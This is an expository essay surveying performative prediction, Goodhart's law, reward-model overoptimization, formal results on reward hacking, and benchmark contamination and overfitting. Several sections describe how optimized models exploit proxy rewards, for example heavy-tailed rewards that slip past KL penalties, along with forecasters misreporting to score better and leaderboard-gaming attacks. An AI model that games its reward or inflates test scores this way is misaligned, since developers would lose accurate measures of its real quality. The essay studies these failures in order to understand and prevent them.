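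Performativity differs from gaming in that nobody has to intend it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) illustrates this with a navigation app that recommends the fastest route out of a concert. So many drivers take the route that it becomes congested and is no longer the fastest, though none of them wanted to mislead the app. The effect can also be welcome. Some American school districts predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. If the help works, the pupils graduate and the prediction turns out to be wrong.

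The two failures also leave different evidence. When a school hires its own graduates for a few months, its employment figure rises but the graduates' prospects don't, so anyone who checks on them a year later can see the discrepancy. If a school instead attracts better students because of its rank, a later check will confirm that the students are better but can't show that the ranking caused the improvement.

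### Retraining on data that a model has changed

Hennessy and Goodhart's lender might keep refitting its formula. For a broad class of prediction problems, Perdomo and colleagues worked out when a formula refitted this way eventually stops changing.

A predictive model is defined by a list of numbers, θ. A data point, z, consists of some facts about a case and its outcome, such as a borrower's income and whether the borrower repaid. In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a distribution that stays the same whatever the model predicts. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a distribution map, D(θ), which is the distribution of data that appears once somebody has deployed model θ. The loss, ℓ(z; θ), measures how badly the model predicts data point z. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

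PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θ)

The model appears twice in this definition because it makes the predictions and shapes the data that people use to judge them. A model can therefore be good in two senses. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that this model has produced, so retraining it on that data gives the same model back.

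Suppose developers repeatedly deploy a model, collect the resulting data and fit a new model to them. Whether this process settles down depends on three numbers:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If two models are a distance d apart, their data distributions are at most ε × d apart. (The distance between distributions is how far one would have to move the data points, on average, to turn one distribution into the other.)
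- γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its lowest point. A large γ means that the data pin down the best model firmly.
- β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if ε is less than γ/β. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. They also constructed examples in which retraining never converges because one of the conditions fails.

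As an example, suppose a publisher forecasts a shop's weekly sales of a book, and the shop buys advertising according to the forecast. On average, the shop sells

10 + 0.5 × forecast

copies. Without a forecast it buys no advertising and sells 10. The publisher sees this and forecasts 10, so sales rise to 15. The next forecast is 15, and sales rise to 17.5, then 18.75, and so on toward 20. At 20 the forecast is exactly right, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. If the loss is the squared error, β and γ are equal, so the theorem requires ε to be less than 1. Here ε is 0.5, and the remaining distance to 20 halves every week.

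With a stronger response, the process can fail even though a correct forecast exists. Suppose a town's residents avoid its beach when they expect crowds, and the number of visitors is 40 minus the forecast. A forecast of 20 would be correct. But a forecaster who starts by announcing 40, the number of visitors on a day without a forecast, will see nobody, announce 0, see 40, and alternate between the two forever. This is Morgenstern's endless chain of reactions, and here ε is exactly 1. Averaging the two results, instead of always using the latest one, would give the correct forecast of 20, so the problem can be solvable even when the simplest method fails.

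For a fixed text, D(θ) is the same whatever model anyone deploys, so ε is zero. It may be above zero for human graders who read a model's work. In practice nobody knows ε in advance, and the theory also relies on the strong simplifying assumption that deploying the same model twice always produces the same data. Law school rankings don't fit that assumption well, because the effect of this year's ranking depends on the reputations that earlier rankings created.

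The theory also covers gaming. Borrowers who falsify their figures in response to a lender's formula also change the data, so Perdomo and colleagues can treat them as a special case. The convergence theorem therefore applies to both honest and dishonest reactions, and a developer can't use it to determine which is happening.

### Accurate forecasts of a disturbed world

Once the publisher's forecast reaches 20, an auditor who compares it with weekly sales will find no error on average. But without the forecast the shop would sell 10, so the match doesn't show that the publisher has discovered how many copies people want to buy. Under performativity, successful retraining makes a forecast accurate about sales it has influenced, so accuracy after feedback can't show that a standard was left undisturbed.

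Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data such a model generates never contradict it. Finding the undisturbed value requires data from before the model settled, or from places it didn't reach. In the publisher's early records, a forecast of 10 led to sales of 15, and a forecast of 15 led to sales of 17.5. Each extra copy in the forecast therefore adds half a copy to sales, and a forecast of zero would mean sales of 10. This calculation fails if demand was also growing for another reason, so withholding the forecast from a random half of shops would be safer.

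A model can reduce its performative risk in two ways, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering. Learning means predicting the present data better, while steering means changing the data so that they are easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic works for pupils taking an exam. Suppose that 70% of one group and 30% of another would pass if every pupil were given a 50% chance of passing. Forecasts also encourage or discourage pupils, moving their pass rate by a fifth of the difference between the forecast and 50%.

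The stable forecasts, 75% and 25%, come true exactly, but they don't minimize squared error. Forecasts of about 83% and 17% lower the average squared error slightly, from 0.188 to 0.183, even though the actual pass rates are then about 77% and 23%. They do so by pushing the pass rates closer to 100% and 0%, where outcomes are easier to predict. As a result, the weaker group fails more often. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when feedback is weak and the loss is well behaved, so the conflict is then small.

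The usual test of a forecaster's probabilities is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 70% of the days for which the forecast is 70%. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that a forecaster can always achieve something very close to calibration efficiently, however abruptly people react to the forecasts, as long as the forecaster may choose between forecasts at random. This answers Morgenstern's objection without the continuity assumption that the 1954 argument needed.

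The same paper shows how little this can be worth. Imagine an event whose probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise, so that no single forecast is correct. Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin each day to choose between 50% and a number very slightly above it. The event then happens about half the time, and any test that treats nearly equal forecasts alike will show almost no gap between forecast and frequency. Yet the average squared error is about 0.25, essentially the worst that any forecast could achieve. A forecast of 0% or 100% would have had an average squared error of only 0.01, because it would have made the event almost impossible or almost certain.

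It doesn't follow that the forecaster ought to announce 0% or 100%. If the event is a pupil's failure, 0% is much better, and if it is a recovery from illness, 100% is. The squared error is the same for both, so choosing between them requires a separate judgment about which outcome is good.

### Targets that a forecast can't move

Boeken and colleagues propose predicting a target that the forecast doesn't affect, which they call forecast-invariant. In the Covid example, the forecast influences the outbreak only through the government's decision about social distancing. So the forecaster can make two conditional predictions, that there will be no outbreak with distancing and that there will be one without it. Both stay correct whatever the government does after hearing them. Climate scientists already do something similar when they publish a range of future temperatures for different levels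 of pollution.

The publisher could do the same. Suppose the shop buys one advertisement for every four copies in the forecast, and each advertisement sells two more copies, which gives the formula 10 + 0.5 × forecast. The publisher could forecast 10 sales plus two for each advertisement, instead of forecasting 20 sales. That forecast would be right from the first week, without any retraining, and would show what sales would have been without advertising.

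The method requires the forecaster to identify every way the forecast affects the outcome. If customers also see the forecast and buy the book because it looks popular, the number of advertisements accounts for only part of the forecast's effect. Boeken and colleagues prove that, if a forecaster knows only which variables affect which others, forecast-invariance is the only guarantee that a correct conditional forecast exists. A correct forecast may exist without forecast-invariance, but to be sure of that, the forecaster would need to know more about how people react.

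Paying forecasters for accuracy causes a further problem, because the usual scoring rules don't reliably reward correct forecasts even when the target is forecast-invariant. Suppose a government will choose whichever of two policies has the lower forecast risk of disaster, and the true risks are 20% for the first and 90% for the second. If a forecaster reports these honestly, the government will choose the first policy and the forecaster can expect a squared error of 0.16. If the forecaster instead claims that the first policy has a 95% risk, the government will choose the second, and the expected error will fall to 0.09 because a near-certain disaster is easier to predict. Nobody will test the false claim, because the government won't have adopted the first policy. Boeken and colleagues propose either tying the forecaster's reward to how well the decision turns out or scoring an estimate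 of how far the forecast was from the probabilities it brought about.

In the school, the number of the program's essays a teacher has read might affect how they grade. If the essays affect grading in no other way, the engineer can ask what grade an essay would get from a teacher who has read none of them, and the program's success won't change the answer. But the engineer needs such teachers to check the answer, and they become harder to find as more people read the program's essays.

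## Does outside origin protect a measure under strong optimization?

Suppose the engineer does find teachers who have never read the program's essays, and no answers have leaked. Whether higher grades still mean better essays then depends largely on how the gap between grade and quality changes as grades get very high.

### Four ways for a score to separate from its goal

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of Goodhart's law. In the regressional variant, which they write "cannot be avoided" with an inexact measure, selecting for high scores also selects for lucky errors, as with the best of the engineer's fifty programs. Outside origin doesn't prevent this, because honest grades contain errors too.

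In the extremal variant, optimization reaches a range where the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limit, so a formula that links its ordinary readings to storm damage will fail in a hurricane. Outside origin doesn't help here either, because even untampered records of ordinary weather contain no hurricanes.

The causal variant occurs when an intervention breaks the link between score and goal. For example, if a company uses wind records to choose a site and then builds many windmills there, the windmills will slow the wind and the records will no longer be accurate for that site.

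In the adversarial variant, people with their own aims exploit the measure. According to a story that may not be true, British authorities in India paid a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. Before the reward, a dead cobra probably meant one fewer live cobra. Outside origin keeps this kind of exploitation out of the original records, but it doesn't prevent it later.

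### When a higher score keeps helping

The simplest mathematical case is the regressional one. The score is M = G + ξ, where the goal G and the discrepancy ξ are independent and each follows a standard bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Consider only the candidates whose score is exactly m. Because G and ξ have the same distribution and contribute to the score in the same way, they must have the same average among these candidates. The two averages add up to m, so

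average of G, given M = m, is m/2

A candidate who scores 4 has an expected quality of 2, and one who scores 10 has an expected quality of 5. On average, half of each extra point is real quality and half is error, so raising the score still helps. For bell curves of different widths, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the real share as the variance of G divided by the sum of the two variances. That formula produces the 0.8 in the example of the fifty programs.

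The score gets worse at ranking the best candidates. Its correlation with the goal is 0.71 among all candidates but only about 0.2 among those who score above 6, because their scores are nearly equal while their quality still varies. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this case benign in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, because the correlation fades to zero but the goal keeps rising.

### When one huge error wins

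When a score is the sum of two values drawn from the same bell curve, a high score is usually split about evenly between them because very large values are so rare. For a total of 10, two values of 5 are far more likely than a 10 and a 0. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x, so a high score is more likely to come from a single enormous value.

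In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) assumed that the discrepancy between the score and the goal is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail. They proved that, under these conditions, as the minimum score rises, the average goal value among the candidates who reach it falls back to the average for all candidates.

Suppose quality G follows a standard bell curve, as before, but the discrepancy exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1. One in 1,000 candidates then has a discrepancy above 10, but fewer than one in 10²³ has a quality above 10. Almost every candidate who scores above 10 is therefore of ordinary quality with a very large discrepancy.

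| Minimum score | Average goal with a bell-curve discrepancy | Average goal with the heavy-tailed discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

Some selection helps under either discrepancy. When the discrepancy is heavy-tailed, further selection eliminates the gain, and an engineer who looked only at the scores would not notice the loss.

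The result depends on how heavy the discrepancy's tail is compared with the goal's. If both have the same heavy-tailed distribution, the symmetry argument still applies and the average goal is still m/2, although the top scorers are now a mixture of superb candidates and ordinary ones with huge errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that when both follow power laws, such as the 1/x³ above, and the goal's tail is heavier, the correlation among top scorers approaches 1.

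They also explain how the correlation can become negative, which is their strong form of Goodhart's law. Suppose quality ranges from 0 to 1, the minimum score is 10, and the discrepancy follows the same 1/x³ rule. A candidate of quality 0 needs a discrepancy of at least 10 to get in, and discrepancies above 10 average 15, so the average score is 15. A candidate of quality 1 needs a discrepancy of only 9, and discrepancies above 9 average 13.5, so the average score is 14.5. Among those who get in, the worst candidates therefore score higher on average than the best.

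El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule for such cases. If a measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, selecting fewer than about the top 49% of candidates can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

### Why staying close to the base model may not help

Developers usually try to prevent over-optimization by penalizing a model for moving away from the base model, the version before reinforcement learning. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, they divide the probability that the trained model gives each output by the probability that the base model gives it, take the logarithm, and average over the trained model's outputs. Training maximizes the average reward minus a multiple of this divergence.

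Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty fails when the reward is heavy-tailed. Suppose the base model produces outputs with a reward above t with probability 1/t³. A trained model could produce them with probability 10/t and otherwise behave like the base model. This adds at least about 10 to the average reward, because 10/t × t = 10. If t is 1,000, the model produces these outputs 1% of the time and the divergence is about 0.15. If t is a million, it produces them once in 100,000 times and the divergence is about 0.0003. The average reward is just as high, but the penalty is almost zero and the model is no more useful than the base model.

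The trick doesn't work if the probability of a reward above t falls exponentially, as e⁻ᵗ. Outputs with very high rewards are then so improbable under the base model that the divergence approaches 10 instead of zero. Kwa and colleagues also proved that weakening the penalty raises the goal without limit if the goal and the discrepancy are independent and both light-tailed, and the goal has no upper limit.

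These theorems show that a bad model can earn a high reward with little divergence from the base model, but they don't show that training will find such a model. Kwa and colleagues examined two publicly available reward models and found rewards that looked light-tailed. They also searched for text that one of the reward models would overrate. The best example they found had a reward of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. But it was so improbable under the base model that producing it 1% of the time would have required a divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. A more powerful search might find a worse example, and light-tailed rewards suggest, but don't guarantee, light-tailed errors.

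### When errors depend on quality

Most of these results assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped that assumption. For bell curves, they found that the average goal among candidates scoring above a high threshold m is approximately

m × (Var(G) + Cov) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ) + 2 × Cov)

where Cov is the covariance between goal and discrepancy. If the goal has a variance of 4 and the discrepancy a variance of 1, each extra point of score brings 0.8 points of quality when the two are independent. It brings 0.71 if the covariance is 1, and a full point if it is −1. Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both tails are light.

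That conclusion is too broad, because their proof covers only cases where quality and error jointly follow a bell curve. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which quality follows a standard bell curve, candidates with quality between −1 and 1 have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other candidates are scored exactly. A score of 10 could come from a quality of 10, but a quality near 1 with an error near 9 is far more likely. However high the minimum score, the average quality of the candidates who meet it never gets much above 1. This happens even though quality and error both have light tails and the errors average zero at every level of quality.

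Dependence combined with heavy tails can be worse. In another example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, the worst candidates tend to have the largest discrepancies, and the average value of the goal falls to its minimum as the required score rises. A thinner tail makes the average fall faster, because a huge discrepancy then requires an even worse candidate. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the average value of the goal falls without limit, although the discrepancy has the same mean and variance at every level of quality.

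### Over-optimization in reward models

Gao and colleagues measured the effect in language models. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it compare pairs of answers and used 100,000 of these comparisons to train and test smaller proxy reward models. They then optimized language models against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

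They optimized in two ways, with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score under best-of-n would peak at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers, and would fall with more answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

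Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. Penalizing KL divergence had about the same effect as stopping training earlier. Regressional error alone can't explain the curves, because if the gold score and the proxy's error were independent and normally distributed, the gold score would never start to fall.

Kwa and colleagues suspect that the downturn comes from dependence between error and quality, because the reward models they examined looked light-tailed. But they say OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails.

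Later work has mostly confirmed the curves. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. They used the judgments of the language model GPT-4 in place of the gold score, and the reinforcement learning formula fitted well. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the exact formula may not matter much.

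Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explained why the gold score initially rises in proportion to d. If the true rewards of answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of n answers is about σ × √(2 ln n) above average, and choosing it produces a KL divergence of roughly ln n. The gain is therefore about σ × √(2 × KL). They proved that no method can exceed this gain in their model.

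They also supplied something that Gao and colleagues had been unable to describe cleanly, the effect of the number of comparisons. If people compare C pairs of answers, they learn nothing about answers outside those pairs, so the most anyone can do is pick the best of at most 2C answers. This gives a combined limit:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of KL and ln(1 + 2C))

Increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the second limit by only about 37%. Aouad and colleagues tested this range with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For their smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln C) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, while a straight line in C explained 57.1%. A curve based on ln C fit almost as well as the √(ln C) curve, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. All of these experiments used a model in place of human raters,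 whose judgments may fail in other ways.

### Proxies that are safe at any strength

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when raising a proxy reward can never lower the true reward. A policy is the rule by which an AI system chooses its actions, and J(π) is the average total reward of policy π. Two reward functions are hackable if there are two available policies, π and π′, with

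J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot cleans each room completely or not at all. This proxy sometimes ranks two policies equally when one is better, but it never ranks the worse one higher.

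The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can choose at random. Cleaning the attic half the time and nothing otherwise averages half a point on both the true measure and the proxy. Always cleaning only the kitchen scores a full point on the true measure and zero on the proxy. The proxy therefore ranks the attic policy higher, even though it is worse on the true measure.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. If the available policies include a range within which every action's probability can vary slightly, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them treats all the policies as equal. Average reward is a weighted sum of how often the system takes each action in each situation, so except in those two cases, some small change in behavior raises one average reward and lowers the other. Considering only policies that score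 nearly as high as possible on the proxy doesn't help, because they still include such a range.

Restricting the system to a finite list of policies does help. Skalse and colleagues proved that every true reward then has an unhackable proxy that is neither equivalent to it nor constant. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition, that the policies must differ in more than one direction. If there are only two policies and they differ in true reward, a proxy that distinguishes them must rank them either as the true reward does or in the opposite order. The engineer who chooses among fifty finished programs has a finite list, but the theorem guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists, and the teachers' grades may not be one.

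A guarantee can be useful even if it covers only two policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a repaired proxy isn't hackable on the pair consisting of the original policy and the best policy according to that proxy. Moving from the original policy to the final one therefore does no harm, but the proof doesn't cover the policies in between.

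Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of hackability is strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if training would never reach the policies that cause the trouble. Their theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of safety, but it doesn't imply that any particular system will fail.

### What the proxy leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modeled a world where several features that people value compete for limited resources, and a proxy counts only some of them. They proved that if optimization converges, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted feature were any higher, the optimizer could still raise the score by moving resources from it to a counted feature.

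Whether optimizing a proxy makes the world worse depends on what people lose. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two features, happiness x and beauty y. True value is x + y, neither feature can fall below zero, and limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ be at most 20. Maximizing a proxy that counts only happiness produces about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. If the world started with 3 units of each, its value falls from 6 to about 4.25. If it started with 2 of each, its value rises from 4 to about 4.25.

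Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call their condition for guaranteed harm compactness. Roughly, it means that nobody can keep sacrificing one feature for another forever without exceeding the resource limit or falling below a given level of true value. If this condition holds and some omitted feature can fall far enough, optimizing the proxy can push true value below any level.

Neth argues that this condition is too weak and too strong. It holds in the example of happiness and beauty, yet the world that started with 2 of each improved, because beauty couldn't fall below zero. It also excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can fail in those cases too. Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum today and that every possible world with that feature at its minimum is worse than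 today's. Harm then follows directly from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem.

Actual Balance nearly assumes its conclusion, but it is easier to investigate than compactness. For the school, the question is whether essays with no original ideas, however polished, would be worse than today's essays. Neither condition shows how soon the harm would begin.

### Origin as evidence

None of these theorems depends on where a measure came from. Their conditions concern the tails of the goal and the discrepancy, the dependence between them, the available policies and resources, and the strength of the optimization. If an engineer wrote a formula that happened to give every possible essay the same grade as the teachers would, a program trained on it would go wrong at exactly the same point as one trained on the teachers' grades.

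Outside origin could still be evidence about the discrepancy. Teachers who had never heard of the program can't have planted errors for it to exploit. But borrowers who falsify their accounts may do so most when they are least likely to repay, which is the harmful kind of dependence. Records made before anyone had a reason to cheat are less likely to contain this dependence.

Two recent results give this argument some support. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that any misspecification, however small, allows some catastrophic proxy. But the proxy in the proof is artificial, and according to the paper, most natural proxies that meet a strong condition are likely to be well aligned. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe unless its proxy contains an enormous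 amount of information about the true goal. Twenty years of grades probably contain more of that information than a short formula. The paper also proves that even a poor proxy can bring improvements if the agent's capabilities are sufficiently constrained.

The argument's weakness is that its evidence comes from ordinary cases, while the failures happen in extreme ones. An engineer with 10,000 essays from the school's files can learn very little about a kind of essay that pupils would write once in a million. Independence doesn't carry over reliably either. The teachers' errors may have been unrelated to quality among the pupils' essays but be closely related to it among the program's.

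Honest, unbiased errors can also mislead an optimizer. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an article about AI alignment, describes a choice among ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and their estimated values have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and their estimated values have a standard deviation of $100. Every estimate is right on average, but the action with the highest estimate will be one of the bad ones about nine times in ten. Similarly, a program that searches for high grades will tend toward unfamiliar kinds of essay, where the teachers' judgment is least reliable.

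In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can know in advance the tail of the discrepancy between a measure and the true goal, because nobody can write that goal down. They conclude that developers can't predict where optimization will become harmful, that the strong form of Goodhart's law is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, and that optimization needs a limit. Their point about prediction is convincing, but not knowing the tail is no reason to assume it is heavy, and the reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared light-tailed.

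A developer may also be able to find the peak without predicting it, by stopping once separate evidence shows that progress toward the goal is falling, as Neth suggests. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold model could provide that evidence because nobody was optimizing against it directly.

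## Do fixed texts and test sets stay valid when models are trained toward them?

Developers of real systems have no gold model, so they usually rely on a test set, a fixed collection of questions with known answers that they try to keep out of training. Some popular test sets are many years old, and thousands of people have tried to score well on them. Researchers can check whether such a test is still valid by writing a new one with the same procedure and comparing models' scores on the two.

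### Three ways to inflate a score

A contaminated model scores lower on new questions, and it may also be able to recite the old ones or supply details that nobody could work out from them.

Scores can also become inflated when no model has been trained on the test. Developers who repeatedly check their results on one test and keep whatever scores best will gradually fit their models to its particular questions, which is called adaptive overfitting. Scores again drop on new questions, but the model can't reproduce the old questions from memory. The drop should be larger for models whose developers checked the test more often.

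Narrow training means training on many examples of the kind of item in the test. A model trained on thousands of short arithmetic problems will probably do just as well on new ones, so its developers would need separate evidence of broader ability, such as its results on longer problems or a real company's accounts. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) counts narrow training as contamination, even when it is deliberate, because it undermines claims that a model can learn a new kind of task from a few examples. It needs a separate name here because the usual checks for contamination can't detect it.

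All three problems can affect log-loss on held-out text as well, since that is also a score on a fixed test.

### How scores reveal hidden answers

Scores can reveal a test's answers even when the organizer keeps every answer secret. Blum and Hardt (2015) describe an attack that does this in *The Ladder*. Suppose a contest requires yes-or-no labels for 4,000 items and reports the share that each submission gets right. A contestant who knows nothing about the items submits 400 lists of random guesses. By luck, about half of the lists score above 50%, by an average of 0.6 percentage points. The contestant then takes a majority vote among those lists on each item.

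Each of these lists is right very slightly more than half the time on the scored items, and the vote combines these advantages. The combined list scores about 57%, whereas the best of the 400 random lists scores only about 52%. On items the organizer did not use for scoring, the combined list is right only half the time. The inflation in the score is small, but submitting four times as many lists doubles it.

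Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, used artificial data to show that ordinary research habits can have a similar effect. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 variables, and gave every case a random label, so no formula could predict the labels of new cases with more than 50% accuracy. A simulated analyst kept the variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined the 500 strongest into a formula. The formula was over 63% accurate on the held-out set. The analyst had used that set only to confirm findings from the training set, which most people would consider good practice.

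When developers only pick the highest scorer, as with the engineer's fifty programs, a small test inflates the winning score much more than a large one. If 1,000 models all have a true accuracy of 80% and make independent errors, the best will score about 81% on a test of 10,000 questions, but about 86% on a test of 500.

Some contestants overfit deliberately. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a particle physics contest with nearly 2,000 participants, in which one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team reached first place on the public ranking but finished eighth when the organizers scored entries on data not used for the public scores.

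### Limiting what each score reveals

Dwork and colleagues' remedy, the reusable holdout, puts a program between the analyst and the held-out data. When the analyst submits a formula, the program compares its accuracy on the training set and the held-out set. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, the program returns the training accuracy, which the analyst already knows. Otherwise it returns the held-out accuracy plus a little random noise. (The program also varies the threshold slightly at random.)

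For example, if a formula's accuracy is 63% on the training set and 61% on the held-out set, the analyst sees 63%. If the held-out accuracy is instead 50%, the analyst sees a number close to 50%. The analyst therefore learns very little about the held-out data unless a formula has overfitted. In the experiment with random labels, this prevented the false result.

The number of questions the program can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set. But the number of answers that reveal overfitting must grow more slowly than the square of that size. Once the analyst reaches that limit, the program stops and the analyst needs new data.

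Under Blum and Hardt's Ladder, a simpler rule for contests, the organizer publishes a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a margin of one percentage point, a contestant who starts at 50% can see at most 50 improvements, however many lists they submit. Most random lists reveal nothing new, so the contestant has little information to use in the majority vote. Increasing submissions from a thousand to a million raises the Ladder's worst-case error by only about a quarter.

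Blum and Hardt also applied the rule to 1,785 real submissions from a contest on photo quality, and it barely changed the top ten. But *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test must grow in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant uses, and *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a way to overfit severely under the Ladder when the test is small. Both remedies address only reuse, so they don't help if a model has already been trained on the answers from the web, or if the test covers only a narrow part of the goal.

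### Rebuilt image tests and Kaggle contests

By 2019, researchers had been competing on the same two image recognition tests, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for about a decade. They often tuned their models directly on the test images, so many people expected severe overfitting. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked for this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They rebuilt both tests by drawing new images from the original sources and following the original labeling instructions, then tested models from the whole decade on the new versions.

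Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, a drop equal to about five years of progress. But the ranking hardly changed. Two of the top four ImageNet models moved by two or three places, and their new accuracies were the same to one decimal place.

Each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. Under adaptive overfitting, gains on the old test should have shrunk on the new one, and the newest models should have lost the most because they had benefited from the most tuning. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They could recover the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by choosing only the easiest images from their pool.

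This is reassuring about reusing test sets, but less so about the scores themselves. The best ImageNet model's score fell by more than 10 points because of a small, unintended difference in how people selected photographs, so its original 82.9% was not a good estimate of how well it recognized objects in photographs generally. The evidence against overfitting is also indirect. If better models handle hard images better, a harder test could hide a small amount of overfitting.

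Contests on the platform Kaggle avoid this complication. Kaggle usually divides each test at random into a public part, which produces the scores contestants see, and a private part, which decides the winner. The two parts should therefore be equally hard. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, also from 2019, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 contests.

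Roelofs and colleagues found little overfitting. In the four contests with the most submissions that Kaggle scored by accuracy, the gap was about one point or less even among the top tenth of submissions, although one of these contests had received more than 35,000. The average gap was within two points of zero in all but five of the 34 contests that used accuracy, and those five had nonrandom splits or very small test sets. One of those test sets had about 4,000 items, but they all came from brain recordings of just seven people. They suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for a test set.

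They did not study changes in rank because leading contestants often score so similarly that chance alone can reorder them. Their results therefore support the scores and the broad ranking, but not the exact order at the top.

Blum and Hardt had already suggested why reuse might do so little harm. If people use a test only to check whether their latest model clearly beats their previous best, they are effectively following the Ladder's rule. Contestants also usually submit real attempts at the task, so they extract hidden answers much less efficiently than someone who submits random lists for that purpose.

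### New questions for language models

The image and Kaggle results come from tests whose designers usually supplied the training data too, and could keep the two apart. Language model developers train on text from much of the web, which includes many tests and their answers. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) examined 30 models and found that the developers of 23 had published scores on public tests without adequately reporting how much of each test was in the training data.

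In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) rebuilt GSM8k, a popular set of grade-school math problems from 2021. People wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model. Zhang and colleagues took particular care to match the difficulty of the original set. When they showed people four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. Two language models from before GSM8k's release also did about equally well on both sets.

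Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size, while the leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Models that gave the old problems a higher probability tended to drop more, which suggests they had partly memorized those problems. But this relationship was only moderate, so memorization may not be the whole explanation.

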